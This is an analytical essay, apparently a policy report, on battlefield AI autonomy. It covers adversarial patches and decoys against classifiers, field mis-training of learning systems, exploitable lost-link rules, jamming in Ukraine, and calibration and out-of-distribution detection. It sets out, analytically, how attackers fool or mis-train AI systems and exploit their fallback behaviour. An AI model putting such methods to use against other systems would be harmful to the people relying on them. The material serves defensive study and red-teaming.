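A more technical line of research looks for inputs that exploit the function a model has learned. The Belfer Center (2019) argued that such attacks differ from ordinary hacking because they exploit inherent limits of the algorithms rather than mistakes in the code, and because an attacker can carry them out with a physical object, such as a patterned sticker.

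Laboratory evidence suggests that secrecy alone is a weak defence. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) trained a small image classifier to 73% accuracy, then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge about the model. An attacker who knew everything about it cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to practise on a home-made substitute model, still cut its accuracy to 18%.

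Those attacks altered digital images, but an enemy in the field usually has to alter the object itself. Zhang and colleagues printed patterned patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detection models. On a computer, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they interfered with the models at low altitude but stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields to fool aircraft at realistic distances.

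They also calculated that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, the software would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, which is enough to track it. This is a little optimistic because it treats each frame as independent, when in practice the same patch at the same angle is likely to succeed or fail for many frames in a row.

Radar gave a similar result. When the team simulated metal reflectors on vehicles, a detection model's score on a standard measure fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score to 56%. The researchers concluded that attacks of this kind pose less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies, and that ordinary camouflage is often cheaper and better. But they studied only attempts to hide things. They left decoys, which the armies in Ukraine are using, for later work.

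*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly found that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail outside the laboratory. It also found that an enemy who already has access to the computers will often find it more practical to hack the AI's data or software than to work out a mathematical trick.

In March 2025, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER, a program to find out how much of this matters in the field. SABER is to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy and attacks the department's own systems. Its targets are ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. The vehicles carry cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. Fooling one sensor may not be enough,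 so DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. The program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

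DARPA's program page, *SABER*, says that nobody has demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown". The case for SAIL-ON and CAML in 2019 therefore relied on reasoning and on examples like the Marines' game, without measurements of how often an enemy could make a fielded system fail. Proposals for SABER were due in May 2025, nine years after the Defense Science Board told the department to expect deception. The plan runs for 24 months, so the work should continue until at least mid-2027.

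### Teaching a machine the wrong lesson

A system that keeps learning during use can adjust to an enemy's surprises, but the enemy then controls some of what it learns from. The Defense Science Board warned that an adversary could "mis-train" such a machine by presenting misleading circumstances. The board thought a machine might adjust its prior probabilities in the field, among other settings. These are its estimates of how likely something is before it examines a particular case.

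A hypothetical guard system watches trucks approaching a base. It starts with a one in ten chance that a truck is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 9. Its sensors then pick up a suspicious reading that a hostile truck is 20 times more likely to produce than a harmless one. The odds become 20 to 9, or a 69% chance that the truck is hostile. The system alerts the guards because the chance is above its 50% threshold.

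Now suppose the system updates its starting assumption after each truck, and treats its original estimate as if it came from ten trucks. The enemy sends 90 harmless trucks past the base. The system's record is now one hostile truck in a hundred, or odds of 1 to 99. When the same suspicious reading appears, the odds that the truck is hostile are 20 to 99, a probability of 17%, and no alarm sounds. The software has worked as intended, so an engineer inspecting it would find no fault.

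The simplest defence, which the Board mentions as an option, is to stop the machine from learning in the field and limit it to the behaviours it acquired in training. But then it can't adapt, and it has the fault described in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), that machines go on using outmoded techniques until somebody retrains them. Designers can also limit how far experience may move an estimate. If the guard system could never assume fewer than one hostile truck in twenty, the suspicious reading would still produce odds of 20 to 19, just enough for an alarm. This would cause extra false alarms at a base where hostile trucks really are rarer than that.

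The SAIL-ON program aimed to develop machines that could learn about new situations without retraining on a large data set. Learning quickly from a few observations makes sense when the surprise comes from weather or unfamiliar terrain, but it also reduces the number of observations an enemy would have to fake to mislead the system.

### Are people any harder to fool?

One objection is that people fall for tricks too, so the argument would also count against them. Haun gives an example from his own record. In May 1999 he saw muddy tracks leading from earthworks to a long metal building, in a village where intelligence had reported tanks. He bombed the building and believed for more than a decade he had destroyed Serbian armour. When he visited in 2010, the family who lived there told him the tanks had left the day before the attack. The building had contained their tractor, their car and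 60 sheep. The clues had all been genuine, and he had drawn a sensible conclusion from them.

Scharre replies that people have some protection machines lack. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly troops will suspect a ruse, and one who receives the coordinates of their own base as a target will assume a mistake. This contrast was fair for the software of 2016, but it is weaker now that general-purpose AI models can reason about whether an order makes sense. The small recognition programs aboard a cheap drone may not be able to do so.

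The better reply is that robots running identical software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that ten sentries each have a 60% chance of spotting an intruder, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten miss is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000. For ten robots with the same 60% chance, identical software and much the same picture of the scene, it could be close to 40%. Scharre warned that a flaw in one weapon would be present in every other weapon of its type. An enemy can therefore use what it learns from a single captured machine against the whole fleet.

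Human errors aren't fully independent either. NATO's pilots had similar training and flew at similar heights, so a decoy that looked convincing to one pilot from above 10,000 feet probably looked convincing to the rest. A military can also vary its software, though this has drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues divided their training data among three models to keep spares, each was weaker and easier to attack than a single model trained on all the data. People and machines therefore differ only in degree, but the difference is large enough that human gullibility doesn't refute the argument.

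### What a trick costs and how long it lasts

A sceptic might say that an enemy's tricks are a nuisance, but that they are expensive and soon stop working. Haun makes the best case on cost. He argues that when bombs are plentiful and targets are scarce, it is better to waste some bombs on decoys than to let real tanks escape. If destroying a tank is worth $3 million to the attacker and a bomb costs $25,000, bombing makes sense as long as at least one target in 120 is real. With a $1 million missile, the figure is one in three. Decoys therefore do the most harm to a force with few, expensive weapons, which Haun thought was a growing concern for the United States. Cheap attack drones reduce that harm, unless the decoy is a dummy civilian car or something else that no one should shoot at.

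Zhang and colleagues discuss how long tricks last by comparing AI with radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's devices and success depended on responding quickly. They divide the response into steps, with days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to install new software and weeks to retrain people. The time needed to notice the attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck, spot checks or statistical warnings.

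The earlier formula shows how much each step matters. Suppose the enemy introduces a new trick every 60 days, and each trick takes 20 days to notice and 10 to fix. The system then spends half its time in condition B, and its average accuracy is 79.5%. If it could detect and report the problem within 2 days, the average would rise to about 91%. If it still took 20 days to notice but then adapted immediately by itself, the average would be 86%. With both abilities, it would reach nearly 98%.

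The durations are invented, and a different choice would favour adaptation over detection. But the calculation gives the strongest reason for linking this argument to the Pentagon's two demands. Short-lived tricks still do damage while they last, and an enemy can replace one that fails. The calculation also shows that the argument doesn't require machines that adapt by themselves, because people who found and fixed problems within a day would do nearly as well if they could reach the machine.

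### Provoking false alarms

If a machine stops and calls for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar, an enemy can also defeat it by repeatedly showing it unfamiliar things. For example, an enemy could end a drone's mission without shooting it down by triggering its return-to-base mode. The Defense Science Board recognized part of this problem in 2016, when it listed fail-safe and return-to-base modes among the design features that an adversary might exploit.

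Checking alarms also takes time. Suppose an operator needs five minutes per alarm, and so can check 12 an hour. Ordinary surprises cause 2 alarms an hour. If the enemy scatters enough painted junk to cause 20 more, the operator can check only 12 of the 22, and a real missile launcher among them has a 45% chance of going unexamined. Zhang and colleagues expected decoys to have a similar effect, overwhelming the people who review an AI system's detections until they are forced to ignore the system.

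Making the machine less sensitive reduces the number of alarms, but it also lets more real surprises through unreported. An enemy can exploit any setting, either by triggering false alarms or by getting real surprises past the machine. Designers can choose the kind of failure that does less harm, which depends on the mission. Missed objects may be tolerable for a drone looking for things to photograph. For a drone about to fire, a needless pause usually does less harm than hitting the wrong target, unless the pause leaves troops undefended.

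Some of the damage is avoidable. Software can group similar alarms so that the operator checks one piece of painted junk and dismisses the other 19 together. A cluster of strange objects is also information, since somebody had to put them there. Most importantly, the machine can report the object, stay a safe distance away and carry on with the parts of the job that don't depend on knowing what the object is. The enemy can still make a drone take a detour, but it gains much less from that than from making the drone fly home.

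## Cut communications: when there is nobody to ask

A drone's report of a strange object is useful only if it reaches someone. In 2012, US military drones needed a radio or satellite link for much more than sending reports. The Defense Science Board described Air Force crews in Nevada flying aircraft up to 7,000 miles away by satellite. It complained that designers had left the pilot's work on the ground, connected to the aircraft by a link, and that this often made operations brittle.

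Communications are contested when an enemy is trying to interfere with them. They are degraded when messages arrive late, incomplete or only some of the time, and denied when nothing gets through. A contested link may still work normally, and a mountain can block communications with no enemy present.

### How a link breaks

A radio receiver has to pick the operator's signal out of background noise, and a jammer adds noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can't. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer 1 km from the drone needs only a hundredth of the power to match the signal of an operator 10 km away. An attack drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers, so the link tends to be worst in the last stretch, when steering matters most.

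Satellite navigation is a separate weakness. A GPS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and converts each delay into a distance. A timing error of one millionth of a second shifts that distance by about 300 metres. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam. An attacker can also spoof them by sending counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position.

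Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation doesn't cut the operator's link, but a jammed drone loses its position and a spoofed one may have the wrong position with no sign of trouble. C4ISRNET's *DARPA claims drone autonomy program an undeniable success* (2019) described modern drones as heavily dependent on satellites and said the older alternative, inertial navigation, was much less accurate. An inertial system adds up the accelerations it measures, so its errors grow over time. A steady error of a thousandth of a metre per second squared puts a drone 180 metres off after 10 minutes and 720 metres off after 20.

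Distance can break a drone's control link even without enemy interference. The radio signals that control most drones travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and the curve of the Earth block them. Over flat ground, an antenna at ground level can reach a drone 100 metres up from about 40 km away, but only from about 8 km if the drone drops to 4 metres. A satellite relay avoids this problem but adds delay. With a satellite 36,000 km up, a picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and a command takes as long to reach the drone.

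Seawater absorbs most radio waves within a short distance. Sound travels further but carries little data. It moves at about 1,500 metres per second, so sending a question to an operator 15 km away and getting an answer takes at least 20 seconds. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2012 that technology could not overcome some physical limits of the sea, and that these limits were "essentially mandating greater autonomy". This is the strongest support for the whole argument because it doesn't depend on what an enemy does.

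### From a lost link to a lone decision

Remote control requires a communications link, and a capable enemy will attack that link because jamming a drone can be cheaper than shooting it down. Some machines will therefore be out of contact when a decision is needed, and they will have to finish, change or abandon their tasks without asking anyone.

In 2012 the United States had little experience of lost communications because, as the task force's co-chairs had noted, it had used its unmanned systems mostly in benign settings. The Defense Science Board listed jamming, physical attack and hacking among the dangers that designers should consider. It added that an enemy could cut communications without any weapon by outbidding the United States for the commercial satellite channels that American drones were using. It also warned that enemy drones with more autonomy on board would be harder for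 American forces to stop by jamming.

The 2016 study listed six conditions that make autonomy more valuable, including intermittent communication caused by an enemy or by operating under water. The Defense Science Board said airborne cameras already collected more than any foreseeable network could carry, even with no one interfering. It proposed software on the aircraft that would choose what to send over the narrow channels available in a contested area, with a better than 90% chance of including the information about targets. The software would therefore have to make judgements once the link was degraded, long before it failed altogether. The targets it missed would probably include kinds that were new to it, and no one on the ground would see those pictures in time.

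However, the argument establishes only that somebody must decide in advance what the machine does when it has nobody to ask. The machine may not need to be clever, because "abandon the task" can be a single line of code.

### Lost-link rules

A lost-link rule is code that tells a drone what to do when it loses contact with its operator. The drone runs a timer that restarts with every valid message from the operator. If the timer runs out, the drone carries out an instruction loaded before take-off. One such instruction is to return to base, which works well when the link has failed by accident.

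It is less good when an enemy has caused the failure, because the enemy can learn the rule by watching.

| Rule | When it makes sense | How an enemy could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The aircraft is valuable and the mission can wait | Jam briefly to end the mission, then ambush the drone on its way home or follow it there |
| Circle and wait | The break is likely to be short | Keep jamming until fuel runs low, or shoot at a target that stays in one place |
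| Continue the programmed mission | The plan is still sound | Move the target, or put something else in its place |
| Land or self-destruct | Flying on would be dangerous | Collect the aircraft, or destroy it without firing a shot |

If a drone turns back after 30 seconds without a signal, an enemy can cut short a ten-hour flight by jamming its link for that long. An enemy who can also spoof satellite navigation may be able to choose where the drone goes instead of home.

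Designers can make the rule harder to exploit. A ten-minute timer forces the enemy to transmit for twenty times as long, and a transmitting jammer gives away its position. If the drone picks one of four routes home at random, a missile team waiting on one of them meets it only a quarter of the time. But unpredictability also causes problems for the drone's own side, since nearby pilots need to know where it will go and testers need to know what to check. A better rule would depend on the situation. For example, the drone could turn back if its camera is failing and carry on if the task is nearly done and going well. To follow such a rule, the drone has to estimate how well it is doing.

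### Whether to carry on

When communications are cut, the alert required by the Pentagon's second demand reaches nobody, so the machine's self-assessment is useful only if it changes what the machine does.

Suppose an armed drone loses contact on its way to attack a missile launcher. Let *p* be its chance of success, *g* the gain from success and *l* the loss from an error, such as hitting a bus. If turning back scores zero, carrying on is better on average when

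*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* > 0, that is, when *p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9. If gain and loss are equal, it is 0.5.

A working link lets the machine ask an operator. Set *g* at 1 and *l* at 9, and suppose that the operator always gives the right answer but the delay takes 0.09 off the score. Asking then scores *p* − 0.09, which beats both turning back and carrying on for every *p* between 0.09 and 0.99. Without the link, the machine has to decide all those cases alone, carrying on if *p* is above 0.9 and turning back if it is below. Losing the link lowers the score most when *p* is 0.9, where asking would have scored 0.81 and both remaining options score zero. Real operators make mistakes, which narrows the range, but jamming still leaves the machine to decide the cases that a designer would most want to refer to a person.

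The threshold helps only if the machine's estimate is accurate. Suppose the drone reports a 0.95 chance of success and carries on. It scores 0.5 on average if that figure is right, but −1 if the true chance is 0.8, which is worse than a crude rule that always sent it home. An estimate that is too low does less damage in this example. A drone that reports 0.85 when the true chance is 0.95 turns back and gives up the average score of 0.5.

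Lost communications make it harder to check a drone's estimate of its own chance of success. A drone that succeeds on 95% of all flights may do much worse on the flights where it loses contact, because an enemy is likely to put jammers around the things it most wants to protect. Losing contact is therefore evidence that the drone is somewhere dangerous, and a good estimate should fall when that happens.

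The machine also needs values for *g* and *l*, which people have to supply. The Defense Science Board wrote that only humans would keep the right to change a mission's parameters or its rules of engagement, and Directive 3000.09 adds limits for weapons that lose contact. During a blackout, nobody can update those values. If a truce begins or friendly troops reach the target area, the drone may estimate its chance of a hit perfectly and still attack something that nobody wants attacked. Self-assessment can't correct this, but an expiry time on the order can, though it would also stop some missions that should have gone ahead.

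### CODE

DARPA's main attempt to deal with lost communications in the air was Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. Most drones at the time needed a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator to control them continuously. One aim described in DARPA's *CODE* was to let one person supervise a whole group. The aircraft would continually assess their own condition and surroundings and propose joint actions for the supervisor to approve or reject. The software also had to cope with low-bandwidth and broken communication links.

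In 2018 the program tested up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones for three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), a commander gave the group its objectives, and the organisers then cut off its communications and GPS for extended periods. Without live direction, the aircraft followed the plan's intent as they searched for and engaged targets behind a simulated air-defence network, including targets that appeared without warning.

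A final demonstration followed in February 2019, the month DARPA launched SAIL-ON. Six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones flew four runs, and DARPA (2019) reported that they achieved their objectives with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Earlier drones that lost contact reverted to their last programmed mission. Under CODE, the aircraft could share information and respond to new threats as a team. The Navy's aviation command was due to take over the software that year.

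These flights are reasonable evidence that a group of aircraft can do more than follow a fixed lost-link rule. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in war, because DARPA gave no success rate for either series, the enemy was a simulation run by the program's own side, and the test aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those the software was meant for. The plan also gave the aircraft radios to communicate with each other, so a jammer that blocked those as well would cut each aircraft off from the rest.

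The tests also involved little novelty in DARPA's sense. Software with a category for missile sites already allows for one that appears mid-flight, even if its timing and location are a surprise. An Air Force adviser described CODE's tactics as "plays" that users could write for each mission, an approach that suits foreseeable emergencies better than unforeseeable ones.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has created the contested conditions that the 2012 task force said were missing from American experience. GMLRS, a guided rocket, steers by satellite and inertial navigation and has no operator after launch. Its share of successful hits fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–24, and often to about 8% in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The figures came from Ukraine's armed forces by way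 of RUSI, a British defence research institute. Jamming played a significant part, but Russian air defences also improved, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

The most quoted success rates for small drones that a pilot steers by live video come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It put the rate at around 10 to 20% under manual control and around 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation, which removes the need for constant control and a stable link. In combat, software locks on to the target from an average of about 1 km away, up from 300 metres earlier, and guides the drone from there.

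Nobody seems to have measured this gain in a controlled trial. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell such drones. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote it, formerly advised the Ukrainian government, according to Breaking Defense (2025). She claimed that strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed, but the study's percentages imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. She also claimed that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine, but this roughly follows from the same percentages, so it isn't separate confirmation. "Success" could also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

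The low starting point is easier to believe. Bronk, a RUSI analyst quoted in UK Defence Journal's *New paper warns NATO against replacing firepower with drones*, wrote that only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets, and fewer still do decisive damage. Since jamming is strongest near the target, guidance that takes over for the last kilometre should help a lot. Some gain is therefore very plausible, even if the figure of 70 to 80% is too high.

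This guidance does much less than DARPA was asking for. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described homing and navigation without GPS as specific, predictable tasks that need little computing power. Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces the rise of AI drones in Ukraine") that in June 2026 people still flew the drones by hand for most of the journey. The pilot has usually chosen the target before the link fails, so the software only has to keep tracking it. It doesn't have to identify unfamiliar objects or judge its own competence to attack them.

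Some newer weapons rely less on a human operator. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator. Russia had also been sending jet-powered drones by day, although they are more effective at night, and analysts suspected it was doing this to train and calibrate autonomous systems. Machines that choose their own targets need a sound estimate of their own competence much more than other machines do. How often they choose wrongly is not public.

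### Better links

An army can also respond to jamming by protecting the link. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. This figure measures how much the drones are used, not how often they hit their targets. Even so, it is the best evidence against the Pentagon's argument, because it shows that at short range a force under heavy jamming chose mainly to keep the human pilot and replace the radio link with a cable. By comparison, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

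Radio links have also improved. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range Russian attack drones that carry cameras and can relay signals for one another through mesh networks. Satellite navigation can recover too. Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, an improvement that Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes to modernised satellite equipment.

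But even a better link can fail. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that Ukraine was intercepting more jet-powered drones in October 2026, but that disruptions to Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service, threatened that progress. A cable has a fixed length, adds weight and can snag. Each drone on a cable also needs its own pilot, an arrangement CODE was meant to end. These remedies would help an American aircraft thousands of miles from its crew less than they help a drone a few kilometres from a trench, and they don't help a vehicle searching for mines under water.

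### Cheaper drones

The other response is to accept the losses. Russia launches large numbers of Shaheds, long-range attack drones that cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, and CSIS (2025) found that it often lost more than 75% of them. At a 75% loss rate, each drone that gets through costs $80,000 to $200,000, while an interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that drones accounted for about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). An army can evidently fight with machines that mostly fail. Bronk thinks necessity drove Ukraine to fight this way and that Western forces shouldn't copy it.

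Onboard guidance can save money even on cheap drones. If a drone costs *c* and guidance raises its success rate from *s*₁ to *s*₂, the guidance lowers the cost of each hit as long as its price is below *c*(*s*₂/*s*₁ − 1). If the success rate rises from 15% to 75%, that limit is four times the price of the drone. If guidance actually only doubles the success rate, the limit is the price of the drone.

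A low price does weaken the case for self-assessment, but only where a failure would harm little besides the drone. A small attack drone usually can't come home, so abandoning the mission costs its price, *c*, and the threshold for carrying on becomes (*l* − *c*)/(*g* + *l*). Where only enemy soldiers are present, a failure may cost no more than the drone. Then *l* equals *c*, the threshold is zero, and the drone should always carry on, however poor its chances. If there is a bus on the road, the loss is nine times the gain, and the drone's price is a twentieth of the gain, the threshold is 0.895, almost the same as for an aircraft that can fly home at no cost.

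## Self-assessment: knowing the limits of one's competence

A drone that loses its link needs a sound estimate of its own chance of success to decide sensibly whether to carry on. In 2016 the Defense Science Board asked for something close to this. It wanted designers to build autonomous systems so that people or machines could readily tell whether a deployed system was working reliably and within its "envelope of competence", and could act if it wasn't. Under that wording, the judge could be an operator, a second computer or, in self-assessment, the system itself.

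The envelope of competence is the set of tasks and conditions in which a system performs reliably. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, make the idea more exact by tying competence to four things: the software, the context it works in, the outcomes that matter and the standard those outcomes have to meet. Let *P*(*t*, *c*) be the probability that a machine achieves the required outcome on task *t* in conditions *c*. The envelope is then every pair of task and conditions for which

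*P*(*t*, *c*) ≥ *r*,

where *r* is the reliability that somebody demands. A drone that counts launchers correctly on 95% of clear days is inside its envelope on such days if *r* is 0.9 and outside it if *r* is 0.99. The machine can't work out its own envelope until a person has chosen *r*.

Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a self-driving doughnut truck that has to cross a road network without meeting a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts. A useful statement of its competence would be that it can avoid the gang over 80 km, carrying 200 kg of doughnuts at up to 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors are between 0 and 30°C. Unlike a claim that the truck is 95% reliable, this statement gives limits that someone can check before or during a trip.

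### From battery level to broken assumptions

The Board wanted machines to monitor their own health, changes in their surroundings and whether they were still operating within their designers' assumptions. Its simplest example was battery level, which can be checked with one gauge and one limit. Detecting ice on a wing or a jammed radio takes more equipment, but designers know what to look for.

GPS spoofing is harder to notice, but a drone can compare its GPS position with the one from its inertial system. If the inertial error could have reached 180 metres after ten minutes, a gap of 2 km between the two positions means something is wrong. But an attacker who shifts the GPS position by only 150 metres in that time stays within the expected error, so the drone cannot detect the spoofing this way.

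A system has no direct way to measure whether a design assumption still holds. Engineers can write a separate check for each assumption and run the checks during the mission, but Israelsen and colleagues point out that a sophisticated system may rest on a very large number of assumptions, and checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. And a broken assumption doesn't always lead to failure. For example, the doughnut truck may still get through if the gang's motorcycles break down.

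### A service record for machines

A machine that learns in the field may stop behaving as its operators expect. The Board suggested giving operators a record of the machine's training that shows its experience or skills, similar to a soldier's service history and rank. An operator who saw that a drone had learned from 40,000 images of desert and 200 of snow would hesitate to send it to the Arctic. The Board also suggested that people and machines rehearse missions together.

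An officer can infer less from an AI system's record than from a soldier's, so the comparison between them is weaker than it looks. Someone who has driven a truck through snow can probably drive a van through it, and an officer knows this from long experience of people. Israelsen and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that the models people use to infer competence from performance don't apply to AI. Software that recognises trucks in snow from 100 metres up may fail from 300. Its record would therefore have to list conditions and results in detail, which would make it more like the doughnut truck's statement than like a rank.

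The Board wanted the system to alert its teammates during a mission when it crossed a design limit or was about to. Some limits are easy to predict. If a drone has 30 minutes of battery left and is 25 minutes from home, it will pass the point of no return in two and a half minutes if it keeps flying outward at the same speed. With a new kind of missile launcher, there is no such trend to follow, and the system may have no sign of trouble until it fails.

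The Federation of American Scientists noted in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures of autonomous technology in any depth. A system that was confident but wrong about its own competence could cause such a failure.

### Confidence, calibration, familiarity and competence

People use "the machine knows how sure it is" to mean several different abilities. Confidence is a number attached to one answer, such as the 0.93 in "truck, 0.93". One outcome can't show whether that number was right, because a correct answer is consistent with both 0.93 and 0.6.

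Calibration is the match between confidence and results over many answers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a plain test: of all the cases to which a model assigns a probability of 0.3, about 30% should turn out as predicted. To measure the mismatch, engineers sort answers into *B* groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, which *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) writes as

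ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|, summed over the groups *b* = 1 to *B*.

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total, acc(*b*) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. Suppose the drone's classifier labels 1,000 images. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 570 right, or 95%, so the gap is zero. On the other 400, its average confidence is 0.70 and it gets 240 right, or 60%, so the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) suggests looking at the largest gap instead, which here is 0.10.

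A highly confident program may be poorly calibrated, and even a well-calibrated one may give uninformative answers. If a quarter of all vehicles are trucks, a program that ignores the picture and always gives a 25% probability of "truck" is perfectly calibrated.

Good calibration can also hide a complete failure on something new. Suppose ten of the 1,000 images show the new missile launcher and the classifier labels all ten "truck" with a confidence of 0.95. These ten are among the 30 errors in the more confident group, which is perfectly calibrated. Neither the average gap nor the largest gap reveals that the software got every launcher wrong. If the enemy then deploys more launchers, and they make up 100 of the group's 600 images with nothing else changed, the group's accuracy falls to about 80% while its average confidence stays at 0.95. Some newer networks are accurate and well calibrated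 on standard test images, but that result holds for the mix of images in the test.

A detector of unfamiliar input checks whether a case resembles the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, showed that even a perfect detector would miss many errors. They tested 54 combinations of image collections and neural networks, simulating the perfect detector with labels marking the unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half the tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images.

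The detector can also reject good answers. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks correctly identified 94% of ordinary images and 80% of brightened ones. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four right answers for each wrong one. The team concludes that researchers should judge detectors by how well they catch the network's errors. This is sound advice for drones, because an operator cares about strange lighting only if it leads to mistakes.

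A system's competence also depends on what the task requires. If a dispatcher halves the time allowed for a doughnut delivery, the roads, the sensors and the gang are as familiar as before, but the truck is less likely to succeed. Conversely, the drone that stays a kilometre away from every vehicle is competent at its flight even while it mislabels the launcher.

Israelsen and colleagues propose estimating competence from five indicators: whether the machine has understood its user's intentions, whether its model fits the world, whether its planning method is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how well it has done on similar tasks. These indicators depend on one another. In one simulation, a delivery truck correctly forecast a bad outcome, but the outcome was bad because the truck's planning software had not finished running. An operator who saw only the forecast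 might blame the roads and cancel the delivery instead of giving the software more time.

### Declining the hard cases

A machine can use its confidence to answer the easier cases and refer the rest to someone else. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two quantities involved. Coverage is the share of cases the machine accepts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If *a*ᵢ is 1 when the machine accepts case *i* and 0 when it declines, and *e*ᵢ is 1 when its answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

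coverage = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ᵢ and selective risk = Σ *a*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ.

In the example of 1,000 images, accepting every answer gives 100% coverage and 19% risk. Accepting only the 600 most confident answers gives 60% coverage and 5% risk. A buyer can set a maximum risk and ask for the most coverage, or set the coverage and ask for the lowest risk.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that lets a network decline to classify images when it is likely to be wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the network classified almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

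This helps anyone who has time to deal with the other 40%. But the guarantee applies only to new images from the same source as the old ones, and an enemy can change the source. In the drone example, all ten launchers are in the 600 images that the machine accepts, so an operator who reviews only the declined images never sees them.

### When most alarms are false

When novel cases are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. Suppose 1 case in 100 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel cases but also raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 cases, it would flag 95 of the 100 novel ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

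In general, if a share *r* of cases is novel, the detector catches a share *d* of them and the false alarm rate is *f*, the probability that an alarm is real is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Catching every novel case would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that detects hackers. If attacks make up 1% of traffic and a detector is right 90% of the time, about 92% of its alarms are false, according to the University of Texas lecture *Intrusion Detection*. The lecture also warns that people may disable or ignore a system that often raises false alarms.

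The assumption that the detector catches 95% of novel cases is generous. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested common confidence-based detection methods on 14 image models. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, giving a 5% false alarm rate. On average, the methods missed over 60% of the unfamiliar images. If the detector in the example caught 40% of novel cases, only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

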